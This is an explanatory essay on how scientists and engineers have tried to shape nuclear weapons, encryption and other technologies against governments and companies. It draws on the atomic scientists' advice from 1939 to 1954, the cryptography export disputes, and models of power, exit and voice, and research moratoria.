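# How Engineers and Scientists Influence Powerful Technologies Against Governments and Companies

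## What it means for experts to influence a technology

Engineers and scientists who create a powerful technology rarely control it. Governments fund, buy or restrict it, and companies sell it. Either may use it in ways that the people who understand it best think are dangerous or wrong. Since the 1930s, experts have tried to change such decisions by advising ministers in private, withholding results, publishing results that officials wanted to keep secret, writing technical standards, refusing contracts, resigning and campaigning in public. Some of these efforts changed what a government or company did, but many did not.

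The physicists who built the atomic bomb mostly failed to influence US decisions about nuclear weapons. In 1945 a group at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory urged the US government to demonstrate the weapon before using it on a city, but American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August without a demonstration. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design work, was the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons for five years after the war. His advisory career ended in 1954 after he recommended against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, as von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer*.

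Cryptographers, who design and break codes, did much better. Until the 1970s governments did almost all the work in the field, and *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) calls this "a monopoly in practice if not in law". Then university researchers began to publish, over the objections of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US. By January 2000 American companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad after a technical review, under rules in the U.S. Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000).

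### Influence as a difference

It is harder to tell how much of that second outcome the cryptographers caused. The computer scientist Susan Landau, in *The Conflict over Cryptography*, gives much of the credit to others. American industry had been pressing Congress to lift the export rules, and the NSA had noticed that even technically backward states were adopting strong encryption, so it would need to break into computers anyway. By her account, the agency agreed not to oppose looser rules in return for government support for more hacking capability. If the NSA would have given way at the same time without any academic opposition, then however good the academics' arguments were, they did not influence that decision.

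The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, an article of 1957, made this test precise. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts the same traffic down a side street does. Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

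In his example, a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Jones's professor politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at 1 in 100, so M is zero. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, when an attempt to influence someone makes them less likely to do what was asked.

Experts influence a technology when their action changes what a government or company does with it, and the change would not have happened otherwise. Nobody can rerun 1945 without the Chicago scientists, so a historian has to estimate what would have happened from indirect evidence, such as what officials had already decided before the experts spoke and what they did in similar cases where no expert objected. Two of Dahl's conditions also help: the attempt to influence must come before the response, and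 some connection must link the two parties. He imagined a company president whose staff obey every order at once, until an investigator finds that the head of sales had proposed each order first. Checking who proposed a policy first can also help test the influence of a science adviser whose recommendations always match policy.

Dahl also doubted that a single scale could rank different kinds of power. He could bring ten students to a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could keep half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit, but he saw no way to say whether he or the police had more power. The same problem arises in comparing a scientist who delays a weapon with one who changes an export rule. We can assess whether experts changed anything in each case, and how much, but a ranking of scientists by influence would be arbitrary.

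Experts can be right, famous and consulted by officials without influencing a technology. Niels Bohr, whom von Hippel ranks second only to Einstein in fame among the century's physicists, warned Roosevelt and Churchill in person in 1944 of a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Churchill's reaction was that someone ought to lock Bohr up, and the arms race happened. In 1945 officials asked four senior physicists whether a demonstration of the atomic bomb could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. The physicists answered that they could not propose one that would be. The officials had not asked what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, which was the Chicago group's main worry, so the physicists could answer fully without addressing the point in dispute.

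### Persuasion, leverage and control points

The request that Dahl's professor made to Jones was persuasion, an attempt to change what someone believes or wants. The threat was leverage, the power to penalize a decision-maker or withhold something it needs. Experts usually have more means of persuasion than leverage, because they know things that officials don't and often want to know. But an official who understands the argument perfectly may still prefer to go ahead, in which case persuasion won't be enough.

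Experts get most of their leverage from their labour, and it varies over time. A weapons project needs its physicists most before the weapon works. After the first successful test, the government has the design, the factories and a staff who can repeat the process, so it has much less to lose if the physicists stop helping. Experts can also gain leverage by persuading people who already have it. When the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published their case against missile defence in *Scientific American*, they gave members of Congress technical grounds to vote against a system that many suburban residents already hated.

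Leverage is strongest at a control point, which is anything that lets whoever holds it allow or block a technology, such as an export licence, a supply of material, a standard or a skilled workforce. For nuclear weapons the main control point is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. During the Second World War the United States made it at large remote sites such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Afterwards Congress gave the government a monopoly on it, as *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes. Even a physicist who knew exactly how a bomb worked could neither build one at home nor stop the government from building one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that several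 treat advanced computer chips as the counterpart of fissile material.

Software also has control points, such as the vendor's signing key. This is a secret number the company uses to attach a digital signature to its updates. Any customer's device can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it. The National Academies' *Cryptography and the Intelligence Community* (2022) lists signing updates as a major use of digital signatures. If a device accepts only signed updates, a government that wants to put altered software on it must get the company's cooperation, steal the key, or, as is common, find a flaw that lets it bypass the check. When Apple refused in 2016 to help the FBI defeat the security of a dead terrorist's iPhone, a consultant to the bureau found another way in. A program that anyone may copy and run has no signing key to guard. It is harder to control than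 uranium, which inspectors can count, because nobody can recall it once it is on enough computers.

### Leaving, objecting, and when to do it

The usual terms for how an unhappy member of an organisation can respond come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Loyalty is the attachment that keeps someone inside and arguing when they could leave. Hirschman had in mind customers, union members and parents with children in bad schools, but his terms also fit a laboratory well. An engineer can exit by resigning or turning down a project, and can use voice by writing to a superior, petitioning or testifying to a legislature.

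Hirschman thought that easy exit could weaken voice. The parents who would have complained most move their children to private schools, and public school officials may welcome the drop in complaints. Objections inside a weapons laboratory could fade in the same way if its doubters resign one by one. In 2017, William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder concluded from a formal model that voice works only for people who could leave easily and whom the government needs to keep. Their example is the Wallenberg family, who held so much of Sweden's capital that governments kept taxes on it low without being asked. One objection is that people who cannot leave have the most reason to organise, and the model assumes that any organising has already happened. Both views partly apply to experts, since a scarce specialist with three job offers can bargain alone but a junior engineer with a mortgage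 needs colleagues.

Experts can use both of Hirschman's options, exit and voice, at different times. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the bomb project at Los Alamos on moral grounds, and the work went on without him. He later became the first secretary general of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control. A third option is unilateral deployment, in which an engineer puts a technology into use without the consent of the authority that wants to restrict it. This changes the situation the authority faces, whether or not it listens to the engineer.

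When experts try to influence a technology matters as much as how they do it. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British student of technology policy, described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this later difficulty to the groups with an interest in the technology's survival that have grown up around it. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct.

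Experts often see a technology's consequences before anyone else, which eases the first half of this dilemma for them, though they still have to convince people who cannot yet see those consequences. Leo Szilard, for example, was urging secrecy about nuclear fission in the spring of 1939, a few months after its discovery. The second half, the difficulty of controlling an entrenched technology, can even work in experts' favour. By the late 1990s, businesses were using strong encryption and foreign firms were selling it, which made it hard for the state to control.

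### How encryption works

Encryption has two parts, a method and a key. In Landau's simplest example, the method is to shift each letter along the alphabet and the key is the number 3, so that "a" becomes "D". Since the late 1800s, cryptographers have held that only the key should be secret and that the method should be public, so that many people can look for faults in it.

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and its length determines how many keys an attacker has to try if there is no faster method. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. This makes key length convenient to regulate. A US rule printed in the Federal Register (1996) let companies export 56-bit products if they committed to building or marketing systems with recoverable keys.

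For most of history, people exchanging secret messages needed the same key and had to find a safe way to share it beforehand. Public-key cryptography removed the need to share a key in advance. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the first practical method in 1976, though mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already worked out the underlying ideas in classified reports. In a small example, two strangers openly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3, works out 2^3 = 8, and sends the 8. The other secretly picks 4, works out 2^4 = 16, divides by 11, and sends the remainder, 5. The first then raises 5 to the power 3, the second raises 8 to the power 4, and each divides by 11. Both get a remainder of 4, which is their shared key, and neither has sent it. An eavesdropper could work out this key by hand, but nobody knows a practical way to do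 so on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

In a related scheme, the recipient publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a different key for unlocking them. Either scheme allows end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys and the company that carries the message cannot read it. If a court orders that company to hand over a message, it can provide only scrambled text. Officials who want a readable copy have to get it from one of the two devices or arrange in advance for someone to keep a spare key, an arrangement called key escrow.

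### What the state can use

Governments have legal powers to limit experts' influence, and these powers differ greatly from one technology to another. The strongest is classification, which legally requires people to keep information secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, whole categories of nuclear knowledge were "born secret", meaning that they were classified from the moment anyone thought of them until an official released them. The NSA had no such law for cryptography, and its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, publicly complained that the government had too little power over private research in the field.

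So the agency used powers that belonged to other departments. Export control requires a licence to send goods, software or technical information abroad, and US rules treated encryption systems as military equipment. The rules also affected the domestic market, because companies saw little point in developing strong products that they could not sell overseas. But Foley notes that by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the rules to publications was unconstitutional. A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act only stops an inventor who has applied for a patent from disclosing the invention, so it does not cover a researcher who publishes without applying.

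A government can use procurement to influence a technology without forbidding anything. When the National Bureau of Standards announced the Data Encryption Standard in 1976, it intended the method for the government's less sensitive messages and hoped that private companies would use it too. A customer as large as the government can shift a market towards the design it prefers. It can also threaten to take its business away, which gives it leverage over companies that depend on its contracts.

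### The main historical cases

| Date | Experts | Opponent | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–40 | Leo Szilard | Other physicists | Secrecy about fission | Some journals withheld papers |
| 1944 | Niels Bohr | British and US governments | Early talks with Moscow | Churchill blocked them |
| 1944 | Joseph Rotblat | Bomb project | No further part in the bomb | He left; work continued |
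| 1945 | Chicago scientists | US War Department | A demonstration first | The US bombed two cities |
| 1945–46 | Younger atomic scientists | US War Department | Civilian control | Congress created a civilian commission |
| 1949–54 | Oppenheimer and fellow advisers | US government | No hydrogen bomb | The US built it |
| 1957–63 | Linus Pauling, Andrei Sakharov | US and Soviet governments | An end to atmospheric tests | Treaty allowed only underground tests |
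| 1967–72 | Richard Garwin, Hans Bethe | Johnson and Nixon administrations | No missile defence | Treaty limited it |
| 1974–76 | Paul Berg and colleagues | Other biologists | A pause in gene splicing | Pause, then federal guidelines |
| 1976–82 | Academic cryptographers | NSA | Freedom to publish | Voluntary review only |
| 1986 | Rocket engineers at Morton Thiokol | Their managers and NASA | A delay to the *Challenger* launch | NASA launched; seven people died |
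| 1991–96 | Philip Zimmermann | US prosecutors | Strong encryption for the public | His program spread; prosecutors closed the case |
| 1993–late 1990s | Cryptographers | Clinton administration | No key escrow | The government dropped it |
| 1990s–2000 | Cryptographers, software companies | US government | Freedom to export encryption | The government lifted most limits |
| 1999–2000 | Internet Engineering Task Force | Supporters of wiretap features | No wiretapping in its standards | It declined to add any |
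| 2016 | Apple | FBI | No forced unlocking software | The FBI got in another way |
| 2018 | Google employees | Google management | An end to a Pentagon AI contract | Google let it lapse |

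## Advising from inside the government: the atomic scientists, 1939 to 1954

An expert who advises a government in private depends on other people at every step. Someone has to carry the advice to an influential official, other officials can delay or shelve it, and a politician makes the final decision. The atomic scientists gave advice this way many times between 1939 and 1954. They and their British colleagues helped persuade President Roosevelt to build the bomb, but later failed in almost every attempt to influence what he and his successor did with it.

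### The letter to Roosevelt

In March 1939, two months after news of fission reached America, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for its officers to meet Enrico Fermi, a physicist who had just emigrated from Italy. The Navy asked the physicists to keep it informed. Nothing else came of the meeting, according to physicist Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the government released days after Hiroshima.

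By July 1939, Leo Szilard had worked out that uranium and graphite together might sustain a chain reaction, and he worried that Belgium would sell Germany uranium from the Congo. He took the problem to Albert Einstein. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, and Einstein signed it because his name carried more weight. Its main warnings, reprinted by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), were that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

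Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and a friend of the president, carried the letter. He did not get to see Roosevelt until 11 October, six weeks into the war in Europe. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and wondered where the money would come from, but Sachs convinced him over breakfast the next morning, as the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* recounts. Sachs read from a summary he had written. Roosevelt may never have read the letter itself, according to Zachary Lerangis's Palladium essay *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*.

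Roosevelt gave the question to Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and to an Army officer and a Navy officer. Szilard had enclosed a memorandum proposing a go-between for the administration and the physicists, evidently with himself in mind, but nobody created the post. The Army's representative told Szilard that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that troop morale won wars anyway.

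The physicists had come for official recognition, which would have helped them raise private funds, rather than for government money. Szilard wrote in his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, that the subject of a grant came up through "a comedy of errors". The committee promised $6,000 for materials, which the Army and Navy transferred in February 1940. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction between June 1939 and April 1940. He put some pressure on the committee by threatening to publish his own results.

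Later that year Briggs appointed a technical subcommittee of the physicists who were pushing the work, and told them at the start of its meeting that he would dissolve it at the end. They were discussing spending about half a million dollars. Briggs explained that if the government spent that much and no chain reaction followed, Congress might investigate, and it would be awkward that the advice had come from people who were not longtime American citizens; Fermi and Szilard were not citizens. The next substantial funding, a $40,000 contract with Columbia, began in November 1940.

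So the letter had a small effect. It gave the physicists a committee, some graphite and eventually a contract for reactor research. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars, by Smyth's figures. If Roosevelt had received no other advice on the subject, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by 1945.

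### The British report

The advice that did persuade Washington came from Britain. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated how much nearly pure uranium-235 an explosion would need. This rare form makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. An earlier estimate of the uranium needed had run to tons. Theirs was a pound or two, which was too low, but it suggested a weapon that an aircraft could carry. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and could be ready in time to affect the war.

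Briggs received the British papers and locked them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British project, flew to the United States that summer to find out why nobody had responded, and told Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley what the papers contained. Physicists on both sides of the Atlantic had already been pressing Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research, with little success. Bush had told Lawrence that Bush was "running the show" and that Lawrence could use the internal procedure or stay outside it. When a scientist in England urged Conant to speed up the fission work, Conant ended the conversation because the complaint had not come through official channels.

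Bush and Conant had a reason for this, though it looks absurd given the stakes. They were sifting many proposals, all supposedly vital to the war, and they thought their organisation would stop working if people could change its policy by going around it. They had seen a draft of the MAUD report informally during the summer. The official copy reached Conant on 3 October 1941, and on 9 October Bush took the matter to Roosevelt and Vice-President Wallace. Roosevelt agreed to expand the work. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that in January 1942, after a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had broadly confirmed the British findings, Roosevelt sent Bush a handwritten note that began "V. B. OK" and told him to keep the Academy's report in his own safe.

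Several things had changed since 1939, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, points out that Einstein could offer only a possibility, while the MAUD report had specific plans from a group that was highly regarded in America. A friendly government had sent the report, and a man with direct access to the president delivered it. America was also at war by the time of Roosevelt's note. The scientists had badly underestimated the cost, too, and an accurate estimate might have been less persuasive. The British estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) calculates that the American uranium-235 plants cost more than 40 times as much.

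Bush, an engineer, had himself gained power by bypassing the kind of channels he later defended. In 1940 he and a few fellow research administrators planned a new organisation for weapons research that would report directly to the president. With advance help from Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, Bush got approval in less than ten minutes. Critics called it an end run by a small company of scientists and engineers, and Bush wrote in his memoirs that this "is exactly what it was."

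At the October 1941 meeting, Roosevelt also limited discussion of policy to himself, Wallace, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Conant. Bush had mentioned that British scientists advised on how to use the weapon as well as how to build it, but Roosevelt chose not to copy this arrangement. Bush then told the atomic scientists to make the bomb and leave policy alone. Ord considers this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking on the subject came from the scientists and the politicians spent so little time on it.

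### The race with Germany

Many of the scientists who pressed for the bomb did so because they feared Hitler would get one first. Frisch and Peierls wanted it as a counter-threat, even if Britain never meant to attack with it. Frisch later said that the idea for the bomb was reasonably obvious and that some German had very probably thought of it too.

German scientists studied fission, and the German army took over their research when war broke out. But according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), they never worked out how a bomb would function, and nobody asked them to. The paper concludes that Germany never started a bomb programme that could have failed. The German research cost around 10 million marks, against 2 billion dollars for the American project. By the paper's calculations, Germany could not have built a uranium bomb,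 but a few plutonium bombs might have been just possible if a determined effort had begun by about mid-1940. The historian Mark Walker is kinder to the German physicists, and thinks that whether they "tried" depends on what the word means. He agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

The Allies had some evidence of this at the time. Peierls searched German physics journals during the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to a security officer about a German paper that, taken at face value, suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception. One reviewer in the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* argues that the Americans could be confident only once they had reached the German scientists.

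In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield treats the episode as a warning to anyone who assumes that a dangerous rival is close behind. The mistake was easier to excuse in 1941, when nobody outside Germany could rule out a German bomb, and Ord thinks that racing to build one first was reasonable then. By late 1944 the fear had largely gone, but the work continued. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, noted that he and the undersecretary of war had agreed in March 1945 that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

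Roosevelt had listened to the scientists partly because he shared their fear of Germany. They next warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but to act on that warning, he and Churchill would have had to give up an advantage over a country they already distrusted.

### Bohr and the Hyde Park memorandum

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned at Los Alamos how far the Americans had got. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, while the three countries were still allies, and to start discussing how to control it. Scientists who knew each other across borders could make the first unofficial contacts.

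Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took the idea to Roosevelt, who was sympathetic and suggested finding out what Churchill thought. Churchill met Bohr in London in May 1944 and angrily rejected the idea. Roosevelt met Bohr that August and left him hopeful. In September, the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a short secret memorandum turning down Bohr's proposal. They wrote that the bomb might perhaps be used against Japan "after mature consideration", and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

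Ord believes Bohr had convinced Roosevelt and Churchill then blocked the plan. But Roosevelt often let visitors think he agreed with them, and he signed the memorandum. Either way, Bohr's proposal needed both leaders' consent, and he could not be sure of either. When Einstein heard of the failure, he suggested that they approach leading scientists in the main countries on their own. Bohr refused because this would have broken wartime security rules (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*).

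In hindsight, the plan would have risked little, since Soviet spies were already sending Moscow the secrets Churchill wanted to protect. But Stalin had started his own bomb programme in 1943, and no one knows whether an offer of talks would have made him stop.

### Trying to prevent the bombing of Japan

In March 1945, Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, predicting that other countries would soon have atomic bombs too and that an enemy could smuggle them into American cities by truck. Einstein wrote to the president again, asking him to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk.

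An acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, President Truman's political base, got Szilard an appointment at the White House. Truman's staff sent him on to South Carolina to see James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. When they met on 28 May, Szilard warned of an arms race and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes thought that the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in Eastern Europe and that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. He later wrote that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression.

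Szilard probably did not know how important Byrnes already was. Byrnes sat on the Interim Committee, which the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had set up to advise on atomic policy. On 1 June, four days after meeting Szilard, Byrnes proposed using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and the committee agreed. Byers reports that historians think Byrnes told Truman of the recommendation the same day and that Truman accepted it.

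The scientists' main written protest arrived ten days too late for that meeting. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, had told his senior staff that the committee existed, apparently without mentioning what it was about to recommend. He let James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, lead a study of the bomb's political effects. The Franck Report, dated 11 June, argued that if the United States used the bomb in a surprise attack, it would lose public support around the world, start an arms race and make an agreement on international control much harder to reach. The report recommended first demonstrating the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place.

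When Compton sent the report to Stimson, he undercut it in a covering note. He complained that Franck's group had left out the lives that a quick victory would save and the warning that using the bomb would give the world. Byers finds that the report had addressed both points. Compton also assured Stimson that the committee's Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, would look at the matter within days. On 16 June the panel reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists disagreed about the first use of the bomb, and that the panel had no special competence in political or military questions.

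In July Compton had a colleague, Farrington Daniels, poll the Chicago scientists, and 150 of them replied. They chose between five options:

| What should the United States do? | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a quick surrender at the least cost in American lives | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
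| Demonstrate it in the United States to Japanese representatives, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but not use it in war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and not use it in this war | 2% |

Officials could read these figures as support for either a demonstration or full military use. The middle three options, chosen by 83 per cent, all called for some kind of demonstration first, but the first three, chosen by 87 per cent, all allowed full military use in the end. The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, because it could mean bombing an isolated naval base or a city. Compton told his superiors that this answer matched his own preference.

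Szilard wrote a petition to Truman. His first draft opposed any use of the bomb. The final version, dated 17 July, asked the president not to use it until he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and to weigh his moral responsibility even then. Szilard and 69 others signed it in Chicago. At the Oak Ridge uranium plants, another version spread quickly until the Army stopped it on security grounds. Edward Teller was supposed to circulate the petition at Los Alamos but did not. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it and that he was ashamed. But Teller also had his own doubts, and in early July he had suggested that using the bomb in combat might help by showing people how terrible the next war would be.

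Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. The order to drop the bombs went out on 25 July. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves sent the petition to Stimson's office in August, while Truman was still in Europe, and Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Ord writes that it went through Byrnes instead. The petition did not reach the president in either account.

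Truman would probably not have changed his mind even if he had read the petition. In the March conversation, Groves had told the undersecretary that holding back from using the bomb would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The committee had made its recommendation by 1 June, and the Scientific Panel had supported it. The petition's one effect was to make trouble for its signers. Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets to the British and found none, but many of the other signers could not get security clearances after the war.

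### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The advisers had a much better position in 1949. Congress had put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and Oppenheimer chaired its General Advisory Committee of outside scientists and engineers. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should rush to develop a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, and its designers can in principle make it as powerful as they like.

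In its report of 30 October, the committee estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present nevertheless opposed the effort and recommended making more and better fission bombs. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never build a hydrogen bomb, because it could destroy only very large targets and so might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it an evil thing "considered in any light", but they wanted the United States to propose that all countries renounce it together. They argued that a country that broke such a pledge could not get far without being noticed, since a test would be detectable from far away.

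Other experts with equally good credentials disagreed. Teller had wanted to build the weapon since 1942, and he, Lawrence and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez lobbied officials and members of Congress for it. Glenn Seaborg, the one committee member who missed the meeting, had written to Oppenheimer that he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against going ahead. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners sided with the committee, but Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, a financier, did not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the president that the country could not tolerate a Soviet monopoly of the weapon.

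Truman referred the question to his secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his reservations, but Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. On hearing that they could, he decided to go ahead.

Both sides of the scientific dispute had been partly wrong. Calculations during 1950 showed that Teller's design would almost certainly not work. In 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, and Oppenheimer, who thought it "technically sweet", stopped resisting. The United States exploded a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The committee had hoped that American restraint would encourage the Soviet Union to hold back too, but Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs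 that Stalin would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with a security clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, offered him the choice of resigning or facing a hearing.

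The hearing took place behind closed doors in April and May 1954. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives and the false story he had told security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviets, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing.

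The commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his contract was due to expire. Smyth, the author of the 1945 history and by then a commissioner, dissented. The majority said that they had attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinions on the bomb and had relied on his character and associations. He had indeed lied in 1943, which gave them some grounds. But the government had known of the lie for years and kept him as an adviser, and it acted only after his advice had made him enemies. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

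The government can control its advisers through their security clearances. Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could still lecture and write about nuclear weapons, but he could not see the facts on which officials based their decisions. Other advisers could see that they might lose their access too.

### Do only decision-makers have influence?

Lerangis and Samo Burja concluded from their joint study of the wartime cases that to affect a decision reliably, you have to be the person who makes it. They argue that fame, access, expertise and sound arguments are not enough, and that knowing how the system works only improves the odds. Lerangis contrasts Szilard, who could collect signatures but had no organisation behind him, with Bush, who understood Washington and brought his own people. Bush also left most questions about using the bomb to the statesmen and generals, which made him easier to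 trust with its development.

One reply is that the scientists had attempted something unusually hard. During a war, they asked two governments to give up the advantage of a secret weapon, and international control would have needed Stalin's agreement as well. We can learn little from their failure about cases in which officials have less to lose. The Einstein letter and the MAUD report, which asked for something Roosevelt was already inclined to want, were more successful.

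Bad timing may also explain some of the failures. The Franck Report came after the Interim Committee had made its decision. Szilard felt Roosevelt's death as a disaster, but it is a less convincing explanation because Roosevelt had already signed the Hyde Park memorandum. Timing doesn't explain why the hydrogen bomb advice failed, since the commission had asked for it and received it three months before the decision.

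The scientists also disagreed among themselves, which let officials choose the advice that suited them. In 1945 Stimson had the Franck Report from one group of eminent physicists and the panel's rejection of it from another. In 1949 Truman's officials could cite Teller and Lawrence against Oppenheimer and Fermi. Agreement might have made the scientists politically harder to ignore, but it seems less likely to have changed the outcome in 1950, when Truman asked only about the Russians.

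Scientists who did get inside the government are the best test of the thesis. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton advised the Interim Committee, but they endorsed what it had already recommended, so their advice probably made little difference. Bush and Conant were full members, and both had belonged to Roosevelt's small policy group since 1941. In 1944 they too proposed international control of the bomb, partly because of a day-long conversation between Bush and Szilard, according to The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians*. They had no more success than Bohr. If Burja and Lerangis answer that only the president really decided, their rule means little more than that presidents can overrule their advisers. And even Roosevelt could not have carried out Bohr's plan without Stalin's cooperation.

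## Agreeing to hold back research

Researchers can sometimes stop a dangerous line of work without government consent, by agreeing among themselves not to run certain experiments or not to publish the results. A temporary halt is called a moratorium. Everyone able to do the work has to join, because one laboratory that continues can produce what the others are avoiding. The members need a way to detect cheating. They also need to know what will end the halt, such as a date, a set of safety rules or new evidence, because scientists with careers to build won't wait indefinitely.

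### The arithmetic of halts and releases

Suppose that n groups could do the work and that each has a probability p of breaking the halt while it lasts. One group keeps to it with probability 1 − p. If the groups decide independently, the chance that all of them do is

P(halt holds) = (1 − p)^n

With 20 groups and p at 5 per cent, the chance that the halt holds is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. There is therefore about a 64 per cent chance that at least one group goes ahead, even though each group has a 95 per cent chance of holding back. The table shows how likely the halt is to hold with other values.

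| Chance that each group breaks it | 5 groups | 20 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |

For a 90 per cent chance of success with 20 groups, each would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable. The chance of success also falls the longer the agreement has to last. If each group has a 5 per cent risk of breaking it every year, the chance that all 20 hold out for five years is only 0.6 per cent.

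The need for everyone's cooperation also helps anyone who wants something released. A government trying to suppress a computer program needs the cooperation of everyone who has a copy, so one person can defeat the attempt, as Philip Zimmermann did with his encryption program PGP.

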